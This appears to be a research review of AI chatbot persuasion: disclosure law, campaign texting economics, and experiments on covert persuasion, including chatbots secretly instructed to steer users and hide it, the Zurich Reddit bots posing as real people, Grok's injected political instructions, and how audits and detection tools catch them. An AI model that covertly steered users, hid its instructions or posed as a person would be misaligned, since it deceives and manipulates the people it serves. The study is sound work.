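Article 50 of the EU's AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, two days after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting their data. It requires companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. The text the EU adopted in 2024 makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Since 98 percent of the control group recognised the chatbot as an AI, the exception could cover many ordinary chatbots. In the conversations Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied, the label had so little effect that omitting it under this exception would have done little to reduce users' protection against persuasion.

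The duty to disclose still has a purpose where people can't tell whether they are dealing with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their results don't apply to AI-generated posts in a social media feed, where users may have no idea who or what wrote them. The studies of misleading images suggest that labels can help there, though the studies of news and health posts show that labels hurt true content too.

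Article 50 doesn't require an operator to reveal what a chatbot is meant to persuade people of, who is paying for it or what its instructions are. A separate EU law, Regulation 2024/900, comes closer by requiring political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. Advertisers that use personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria they use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say this regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they suggest extending its approach to cover chatbots.

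Rules and proposals elsewhere also focus on where content comes from. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes two 2023 bills in the US Congress, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, which would have required labels on AI-made content but never passed. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 includes disclosure rules for AI-generated images, video and audio, and China requires companies to mark AI-generated content.

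A campaign could therefore give its chatbot the instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, including the one to conceal its goal, and still comply with Article 50's chatbot rule by telling users they are talking to an AI.

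## Refusing the conversation and punishing the sponsor

The people in the experiments on notices had already agreed to chat. A campaign that contacts strangers must first get them to answer, and even those who ignore it may think less of the sender.

### How people judge the approach

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch studied these first reactions in February and March 2026, with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then imagined hearing from a campaign on the other side. Some read about a human campaigner and others about an AI chatbot. In the informational version, the campaigner or chatbot shared information and answered questions. In the persuasive version, the campaigner or chatbot used persuasion techniques to change participants' opinions and adapted the arguments to what they said.

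The table shows how much persuasive intent and the use of AI each changed the average rating on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Persuasive intent, US | Persuasive intent, UK | AI, US | AI, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | −0.18 | −0.23 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
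| Avoiding future campaigns | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the sponsor | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

AI had no detectable effect in either country on interest in taking part, and persuasive intent clearly lowered that interest only in the UK. All the other differences are statistically significant.

The two penalties seem to have different causes. Persuasive intent mainly made people feel that their freedom was under threat, as reactance theory predicts. The use of AI affected that feeling much less, but it did more than persuasive intent to make people agree that "this kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate". People seem to think that a machine shouldn't be doing this job. If so, gentler wording may reduce the penalty for persuasive intent without doing much about the penalty for AI.

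Oddly, people disapproved of the chatbot but were no less interested in talking to it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that interest was already low because few people want to hear from the other side on an issue they care deeply about. But average interest was 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, so it had plenty of room to fall. Opposite reactions may instead have cancelled out in the average, with the chatbot attracting people who dread arguing with a person and putting off people who distrust AI. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to the chatbot, relative to a human, than other people did. In the US, people who considered AI risky were less willing to talk to it.

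The question about future avoidance also described a different situation, in which campaigns commonly used this approach. Respondents said what they would do then, including whether they would ignore or block the messages. Someone willing to try one chatbot might not want to hear from dozens.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected AI to increase the penalty for persuasive intent. In the UK, the penalties for using AI and for persuasive intent instead partly offset each other on four of the six measures. Their estimates imply that persuasive intent worsened views of a human campaigner's sponsor by 0.55 points, while switching from a human to an AI worsened views of an informational campaign's sponsor by 0.63. These add up to 1.18 points, but a persuasive chatbot worsened views of its sponsor by only 0.88. In the US, the penalties roughly added up, with no statistically significant offsetting.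 However, all six American estimates were in the same direction as the British ones, so the two countries may differ less than this suggests.

A persuasive chatbot still made the worst impression overall. But if the penalties offset each other, an honest voter information service would lose more goodwill by switching to AI than an openly partisan campaign that people already find pushy.

Participants judged a short description rather than a real encounter. The persuasive version explicitly described the campaign as using persuasion techniques, which few real campaigns would admit. Saying one would block a campaign also takes less effort than blocking it. The campaign probably had few votes to lose among the participants, because they disagreed with it about something important to them. The experiment doesn't show how undecided voters or the campaign's own supporters would react.

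### How many people reply

Several American campaigns have used AI to text voters. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, said he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used it to make more voters feel listened to (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

Most people don't reply when a political chatbot texts them. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The text introduced the sender as a virtual assistant and invited questions. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that over 10,000 people responded, or about 0.9 percent.

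Companies that sell these services sometimes give higher figures. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Marty Santalucia of the texting firm Vector Political says 5 to 10 percent of people respond. But Santalucia also says the firm sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both statements could be true if the firm texted each person several times, or if it didn't count brief replies as conversations.

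*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites CBS News figures for one campaign in which 1.7 percent of the targeted voters responded. Of those who responded, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

Press coverage in 2026 also repeated the claim that only 73 of about 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. The figure comes from the dollar offer that Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta, and it counts only people who sent the chatbot at least two messages, leaving out another 29 who sent one. Calling the rest unwilling is misleading, since many people scroll past advertisements without reading them.

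Paying people more doesn't guarantee a higher response. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters about their chatbot study, which paid participants for completing weekly surveys and using the platform regularly. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Some of those who didn't enroll probably never opened the email.

None of these figures shows that people refuse to talk because the sender is an AI. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when someone replies. In those cases, people who stay silent are ignoring an ordinary political text. Subtext, which has an interest in promoting its own campaign texting service, describes a 2 percent response rate as well above industry benchmarks. This suggests that campaigns also got few replies before they used AI.

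To isolate the effect of AI, a campaign would have to send the same text to two random groups and tell only one that an AI would answer. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results suggest that the two groups would reply at similar rates.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues worked out what this lack of attention costs a campaign. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the chance that reaching them produces an additional supporter who remains one about a month later:

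cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ lasting effect

In their survey experiment, a chatbot's lasting effect was about 5 percentage points, or one additional supporter for every 20 people. A conversation that cost $3.68 to obtain therefore works out at $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74 per persuaded voter. They compared three ways of recruiting people for a chatbot with a video advertisement on YouTube that viewers can't skip:

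| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 payment, advertised on Meta | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |
| Video on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |

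The published version of the paper gives $48 to $75 for chatbots, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

Almost all of the chatbot's cost goes on getting people to talk to it, so free computing would reduce the highest estimate only from $74 to $73. A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have to pay to find them. If its users would stay for the same argument and were persuaded as often, it could persuade a voter for about $1.

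The comparison with conventional campaigning is much less certain. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect in the survey would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1 percent, for the video but assumed the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

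Even against the $100 figure, the chatbot is cheaper only if it keeps at least half to three quarters of its effect outside the survey, depending on how the campaign recruits people. An intent disclosure that halved its effect would double the cost to between $96 and $148. The estimates also assume the chatbot has its full effect on people who sent only one message. If only people who sent at least two messages count, the cost of the dollar offer on Meta rises from $53 to about $73.

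Video is also easier to scale. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, which would produce 21,000 votes on Chen and colleagues' assumptions. Reaching all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would produce only 5,500. Meta has a far larger audience, but a real campaign might get a lower reply rate there than the test advertisements did, because a university ran the test and people tend to respond more to universities than to other survey sponsors. To get more conversations, a campaign also has to pursue people who are less eager to talk than those who responded first.

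### When irritation would cancel the gain

These estimates treat everyone who doesn't reply as unaffected, but at the reply rates of real campaigns, slight irritation among these people would cancel the gain. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and 1.7 percent reply. If a conversation moves each of those 1,700 people by ten points, the total gain is 17,000 points, or 0.17 points per person contacted. The gain would disappear if the other 98,300 people moved away by an average of 0.17 points. At Wisconsin's reply rate of 0.9 percent, an average negative shift of 0.09 points would be enough.

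The shift of 0.17 points is an average over nearly everyone the campaign contacted. If only one person in a hundred took offence, each of them would have to move away by about 17 points to produce that average, which seems a lot for one unwanted text. If one in ten took offence, each would have to move by only 1.7 points. Mild irritation among many people is therefore a more plausible way to cancel the gain than fury among a few.

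No published study of AI outreach seems to have measured such a shift among people who didn't reply. Measuring it would be difficult. If attitudes vary about as much as in the British experiment on notices, where one standard deviation was 27 points, researchers would need roughly 400,000 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a difference of 0.17 points. They would need fewer if they also knew people's views before the campaign contacted them.

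The closest evidence comes from human canvassers. *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2016) analysed an experiment with 56,000 Wisconsin voters during the 2008 presidential election. A liberal organisation randomly chose which voters would receive visits, phone calls or mail supporting Barack Obama. Canvassers spoke to only about 20 percent of the people they tried to visit, and left leaflets for the others. A separate telephone survey then tried to reach all 56,000 voters to ask whom they supported, and 12,442 answered.

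The researchers compared everyone assigned a visit, whether or not they opened the door, with everyone who wasn't. Support for Obama was one to two percentage points lower among those assigned a visit. The difference was statistically significant in many analyses but not all, so the backlash isn't certain. The researchers could be more confident that the visits hadn't increased support than that they had reduced it.

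The organisation didn't record which individuals the canvassers had spoken to, so the study can't show who changed their minds. If only the 20 percent who opened the door did, support among them must have fallen by five to ten percentage points. If the others also reacted, a leaflet or a knock may have been enough to put some of them off. The sample was also unusual, because it excluded homes with more than one registered voter and had an average age of 55.

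Bailey and colleagues cite other field experiments in which calls, visits or mail increased support for a candidate, and some that found no effect. In one that did produce a backlash, Republicans became less supportive of a Democratic candidate after learning that the candidate shared their views on abortion. Chen and colleagues say real-world persuasion often has minimal effects, citing a review of 49 field experiments on campaign contact.

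The Wisconsin study also shows how surveys can miss a backlash. Among people who rarely voted, those assigned to a visit were less likely to answer the later telephone survey, even though a separate caller conducted it. If the people most annoyed by a campaign stop answering questions about politics, a survey will make the campaign look more successful than it was.

### Telling indifference from backlash

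A reply rate doesn't show whether someone deleted a text without reading it or deleted it in anger. Both reduce engagement, but indifference costs the sponsor only the price of the text, and the next message is as likely to work as the first. An angry recipient may block the sender, trust the organisation less or stop donating, which leaves the sponsor worse off than if it had sent nothing.

Requests to stop receiving messages are a clearer sign of annoyance, though some people make them just to clear their phones. Subtext reports that fewer than 1 percent of recipients opted out during a campaign of nearly 71,000 texts. With a 2 percent response rate, that could mean one person opted out for every two who replied. If 1 percent of the remaining recipients opted out after every message, a campaign would lose 18 percent of its list over 20 messages.

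Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that participation figures can hide damage to the sponsor's reputation. If AI worsens people's view of the sponsor but not their interest in talking, a campaign that monitors only its replies will see no reason to stop.

Some campaigns seem to worry about this. Texting companies told NPR that clients are reluctant to say publicly that they use AI. Santalucia says this is partly because clients want to keep a successful method secret and partly because nobody knows how the public will react. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, which makes it harder for campaigns to avoid the AI penalty by not disclosing that they use AI.

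But voters can only punish a sponsor they can identify. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland resident who got up to five political texts a day, told NPR that she was "super, super annoyed" and couldn't tell who was sending them. An outside group can also text voters for a candidate. Asked about the Wisconsin chatbot, Taylor's campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that it couldn't control what outside groups did. Voters who resent the messages may then blame an organisation few of them have heard of and still vote for the candidate.

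A campaign could test for backlash without surveying anyone. It could text a random half of its list, wait a few weeks and then send everyone the same message under the same name. If people had ignored the first text, both halves should respond about equally to the second. If the first text had annoyed them, the half that received it should reply less, donate less and opt out more often.

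## Covert persuasion and the risk of being noticed

People can refuse to talk to a campaign's chatbot, and those who know its instructions discount much of what it tells them. A sponsor can try to avoid both reactions by hiding the persuasion, for example by having an ordinary assistant slip political arguments into answers about other things. But such arguments stay hidden only if they are rare and mild, which also keeps them from persuading many people.

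Part of the problem is simple probability. Suppose each hidden argument has a small chance, p, of making a user suspicious enough to raise the alarm. If these chances are independent of one another, a sponsor that delivers n arguments faces this risk:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being noticed, the chance that at least one is noticed is about 10 percent after 1,000 arguments and over 99 percent after 50,000. Making more arguments increases this risk, and so does arguing more forcefully, because each argument is then more likely to be noticed. A company with millions of users should therefore expect someone to notice eventually, while a small operation might never get caught.

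### What hiding costs the persuader

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured both sides of this trade-off in a simulated bookshop. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first, and another used a chatbot that did the same. In the other three groups, the chatbot was instructed to steer people toward the sponsored books. In one of these three, it was also instructed to hide what it was doing, and in another, the researchers warned people about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books.

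| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that steers and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot that steers | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that steers, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

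Compared with only listing sponsored books first, a chatbot that steered people toward them raised the share who chose one by 34 percentage points and the detection rate by 14 points. When the chatbot also had to hide its steering, the increases were 14 and 6 points. Hiding the steering therefore cut both the added persuasion and the added detection by about 60 percent.

The models seem to have hidden their purpose mainly by persuading less. They tailored descriptions of sponsored books to the reader less often and were less dismissive of the other books. Such differences statistically account for about 90 percent of the gap in persuasion between the two versions.

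The hidden version was still effective, and only 15 percent of its users reported any bias. Roughly 10 percent of users reported bias even when the chatbot did nothing more than list sponsored books first, so some of the suspicion was probably not a reaction to the hidden persuasion.

Revealing the sponsorship had a modest effect. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept the book. When they learned which books were sponsored and could choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three steering groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

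### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The bookshop chatbot never had to change the subject, because shoppers had already asked it for recommendations. A chatbot used to influence politics usually has to change the subject, and the experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence of how hard that is.

The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with features such as web search and voice conversations, so that people could use it in place of ChatGPT or Claude. Participants could bring a document in which their previous chatbot summarised their preferences. After participants had used the platform for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 people used a chatbot with a secret instruction, while the other two groups used the ordinary version. The researchers assigned one of these two groups, with 632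 people, to end the study with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. This conversation was part of the final survey, which 514 of the 632 answered.

The chatbot had a secret instruction to argue for universal basic income (UBI) with people who opposed it and against UBI with people who supported it. It had to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, then add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. A second model checked whether the addition sounded forced. If a forced addition was in the closing paragraph, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

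The researchers chose universal basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into many everyday conversations. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
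| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about UBI | 54 per conversation | 212 |
| Sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| Sense that it was biased | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.07 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues compare it to the effect of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate.

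The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 percent of its conversations, and 40 percent of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers intervened. Only a third of the group had seen one after five weeks, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. At the earlier pace, reaching 60 percent would have taken another 11 weeks.

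### What the users noticed

Even this restrained chatbot's users were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary version to feel that it was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend, by 0.11 SD in each case. These differences are only barely statistically significant.

Their trust in the platform didn't fall, and they sent about as many messages as other participants. But everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, so mildly annoyed users had a reason to stay. What people said about future use may better predict what unpaid users would do.

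On five-point scales, the hidden arguments moved opinions of universal basic income by 0.05 points and reduced willingness to continue by 0.14 points. A company that depends on subscriptions would probably reject that tradeoff, but an owner who cares more about an election than about revenue might accept it.

The open conversation was about ten times as persuasive as the covert arguments, and it increased people's sense of being persuaded about twelve times as much. So here too, making the arguments covert reduced persuasion and the sense of being persuaded in roughly the same proportion. The comparison is loose, since people rated the open conversation immediately and the covert chatbot after weeks of use.

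### Weak exposure or reactance?

The effect may be small because most people were exposed to very little persuasion. This fits the numbers better than the explanation that people resented the hidden arguments and resisted them.

The tenfold gap between 0.034 and 0.36 SD arises partly because the argument never reached some people. Among those it did reach, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD, twice as large as 0.034 but only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

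The covert arguments were also only about a quarter as long as those in the open conversation, and many had time to fade. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert argument might have appeared weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, or two fifths of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is only suggestive, because these people weren't a random group and the researchers hadn't planned it in advance, but it leaves little of the difference between the covert and open effects for reactance to explain.

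People recognised the open conversation as persuasion far more readily than the covert arguments, yet it persuaded them more, so being noticed was probably not the main problem. Suspicion does reduce persuasion. ChatGPT became 28 percent less persuasive when DiGiuseppe and Robison told people it was biased against their party. But even if everyone reached by the covert arguments had discounted them that heavily, the effect without the discount would have been 0.068 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.09 SD, only a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

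The covert chatbot argued less often and less forcefully against UBI than for it, often conceding the policy's benefits first. It moved UBI's supporters by only 0.022 SD and its opponents by 0.057 SD. In the open conversation, however, supporters moved more than opponents (0.42 versus 0.22 SD), so they weren't the more stubborn group. Their smaller shift under covert persuasion probably reflects the weaker arguments they received.

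One result seems to count against this explanation, but only weakly. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for UBI later received 2.4 times as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. If the effect had grown in proportion to the number of arguments, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment was too small to detect.

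An earlier test on the same platform also suggests that exposure to the arguments matters more than secrecy. For nine days, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and paid participants to discuss the subject with it. This moved attitudes by 0.17 SD compared with a chatbot that presented both sides. The chatbot's purpose was as secret as in the UBI experiment, but here the users brought up the topic. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was indistinguishable from zero after nine.

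### How far the result carries

Covert persuasion might work even less well in real use. It is easy to change minds about UBI, since politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported similar ideas. Participants were also paid to chat, and the platform nudged them toward economics. Ordinary users may give a chatbot fewer openings to persuade them. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, which found that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026.

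But a determined company could do more than these researchers, who used only a cautious written instruction. It could train the model to be more persuasive or have it draw on slanted sources. Its users might have trusted the chatbot for years rather than weeks. Unlike these participants, they wouldn't have signed a consent form that mentioned persuasive information.

A company that wanted a larger effect could have its AI raise politics more often or argue harder. To estimate how users might react to harder arguing, the researchers generated openly persuasive replies to 437 messages that had prompted a covert argument. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer rated the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Where the open reply mentioned universal basic income, the gap was 0.76 standard deviations.

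### False identities on Reddit

A persuader can also argue openly while hiding who is arguing. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich did this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The targets had asked for counterarguments, so the researchers did not have to win their attention.

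The researchers used 34 accounts and didn't reveal that AI wrote the comments. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of around 15 minutes. In one version, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the instructions for this step, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

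Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 percent claimed a personal identity or experience. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts that posted them posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

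The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 18 percent of the personalised comments earned a delta, as did 17 percent of the generic ones and 9 percent of those from a model trained on the forum's own successful comments. The average for human replies was 3 percent.

The human average includes careless replies, while the AI posted only the best of its 16 drafts. But the personalised version also did better than about 98 percent of the forum's most experienced persuaders, so careless human replies can't fully explain its advantage. A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, leaving only 478 of the 1,061 they had commented on. If people who awarded a delta were less likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. A delta also doesn't show how far someone's view moved or whether the change lasted.

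The draft notes that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Reddit's own systems did better than its users. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program* reports that the company removed 21 of the 34 accounts, though it isn't clear exactly when. A platform can look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, which someone reading a single comment can't see.

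The forum's members found out because the researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the forum on 26 April, and their announcement drew about 1,500 comments. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers apologised and promised not to publish their results or use the data again.

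The backlash was fierce, but it came after the persuasion had ended, and it was directed at an institution with a reputation to lose. An operator that never discloses what it did might face no backlash. It is also unknown whether the people who were persuaded later returned to their earlier views.

### Grok and South Africa

For a few hours in May 2025, the chatbot Grok raised a political topic in many conversations that had nothing to do with it. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and answers questions publicly on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one exchange in which a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. Grok answered, then went on to discuss attacks on white farmers in South Africa.

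People noticed Grok's focus on "white genocide" almost at once. When one user asked why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address it, according to SpaceDaily. A covert persuader therefore also has to keep its instructions secret. Velez and colleagues report that their main model kept its instructions confidential when asked.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that someone had circumvented its review process. xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring and, as IT-Online reports, began publishing Grok's instructions so that outsiders could check every change.

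The episode is good evidence that clumsy attempts get caught quickly, especially when the replies are public, but much weaker evidence about subtle ones. A chatbot that only changed its tone when users asked about South Africa might have gone unnoticed, in which case it would not be among the known examples.

### Hiding the method

People may know that a chatbot is arguing with them without knowing how it chooses its arguments. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested this with 24 people in virtual-reality headsets. Each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that opposed their opinion on a subject such as AI ethics or the cost of living. In two of them, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to guess their state of mind and adapt its tone. The sensing was secret until the researchers told participants about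 it after the second conversation.

Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the sensing data. Across all four conversations, they shifted 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position when it had the data. They moved toward that position in 53 percent of conversations with sensing and 26 percent of those without. They moved away from it in six conversations of each kind, so there was no sign of extra backfire with sensing.

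The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot could read emotions. The sample was tiny, and the chatbot always received the data and the instructions to adapt together. It also asked fewer questions and made more assertions when it had the data, which alone might have made it more convincing.

Once participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but it wasn't clear that their opinions shifted any less. Because the disclosure always came halfway through, tiredness or familiarity might explain the lower ratings. One participant knew that the chatbot was using body signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Hiding the method may therefore avoid much of the usual trade-off. The chatbot doesn't have to change the subject, and users have little to notice in any single reply.

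### When detection fails as a check

The risk of discovery deters a large AI company because one scandal can damage its whole business. It does less to deter an operator with many unconnected accounts, as in state influence operations. If Reddit catches one account, the operator can keep using the others and open more. Even if Reddit removed 21 of the Zurich accounts while the experiment was running, the researchers could continue with the other 13. For such an operator, the chance of being noticed matters much less than the cost of replacing lost accounts.

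Detection also matters less when users can't easily leave. Velez and colleagues made switching easy by letting participants carry over their preferences, and participants had other chatbots to return to. An employee whose company provides one assistant, or someone whose phone comes with one built in, may dislike its slant and keep using it. If every major chatbot had the same slant, switching between them wouldn't help users avoid it.

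Some uses provide the exposure that the UBI chatbot lacked. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites an experiment in which writing assistants with a built-in opinion changed what people wrote and what they believed afterwards, often without their noticing. Someone who asks for help with an essay on immigration has already chosen the topic, so the assistant can slant every suggestion without changing the subject. The same is true when voters ask a chatbot about candidates. Such questions are a small share of all conversations, but a popular chatbot still gets many of them. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics themselves are likely to be politically engaged and so harder to persuade.

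People can also discover covert persuasion too late to undo its effect. A political campaign may only need to stay hidden until election day, whereas a company that depends on its users for years has to worry about how they will react later. In the bookshop experiment, most people who had kept a sponsored book still kept it after learning about the steering.

Software could help people notice manipulation sooner. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a browser tool that monitors conversations for manipulative tactics. In an experiment with 150 people, participants followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations in 71.7 percent of choices without the tool, compared with 53.7 percent when the tool warned them as soon as it detected a tactic. None of the other three versions, which included advance warnings, significantly reduced compliance.

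Velez and colleagues are more hopeful about independent audits. Covert persuasion has to show up in a chatbot's replies, so auditors can keep asking the same questions and look for changes. This should work well against a slant that affects everyone, but less well against Velez and colleagues' own chatbot, which argued for UBI with some people and against it with others, because the replies might look balanced when pooled. A sponsor could also slant the answers only for users in a few contested states. Auditors would then need test accounts that resemble the people the sponsor wants to reach. For chatbots that adapt to body signals, Wei and colleagues propose keeping a log of which signals the model received and which instructions it followed.

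## Inoculation and learned resistance

Auditors and warning software protect people only as long as someone keeps providing them. People might also learn to resist persuasion themselves, through training or just by being exposed to a lot of it. If they learned well enough, chatbots would lose influence as the public got used to them.

William McGuire, who developed inoculation theory in 1961, compared learning to resist persuasion to vaccination. Just as a weakened germ prompts the body to make antibodies, a weakened argument prompts people to build mental defences, according to the summary in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026). McGuire was interested in beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People have no practice defending these beliefs, so a decent argument against them can be surprisingly persuasive.

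In an inoculation experiment, researchers warn people that someone may attack one of their beliefs, then show them a weak version of the attack along with a rebuttal. Later, these people and an unprepared comparison group face a stronger attack. The warning gives people a reason to defend the belief, and the rebuttal shows them how. A notice that a chatbot intends to persuade provides only the warning.

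The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* distinguishes inoculation against a single claim from inoculation against a technique. Someone might learn why a particular claim about vaccines is false, or learn to recognise scapegoating on any subject. Training people to recognise techniques is easier to scale because nobody has to predict the next false claim.

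### Spotting tricks and resisting them

John Banas and Stephen Rains published the best-known meta-analysis of inoculation in 2010. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, put its pooled effects at about 0.35 to 0.43 SD. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* reports that the meta-analysis also found "umbrella protection", meaning that people resisted arguments the training hadn't covered. But in Wood and Quinn's review, warnings without a rebuttal reduced persuasion by a similar amount, 0.38 SD. The two reviews pooled different studies, so the comparison is rough, but the rebuttals used in inoculation may add less than the theory suggests.

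More recent research has concentrated on techniques. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five 90-second videos, each about one technique. In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these or an unrelated video, then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique. The table shows how much each video improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, in standard deviations:

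| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

On average, the videos improved recognition by 0.50 SD, but improved judgements of trustworthiness by only 0.21 SD and sharing decisions by 0.17 SD. People can evidently learn to recognise a trick without becoming much more wary of posts that use it. None of these experiments measured whether the posts changed anyone's political views.

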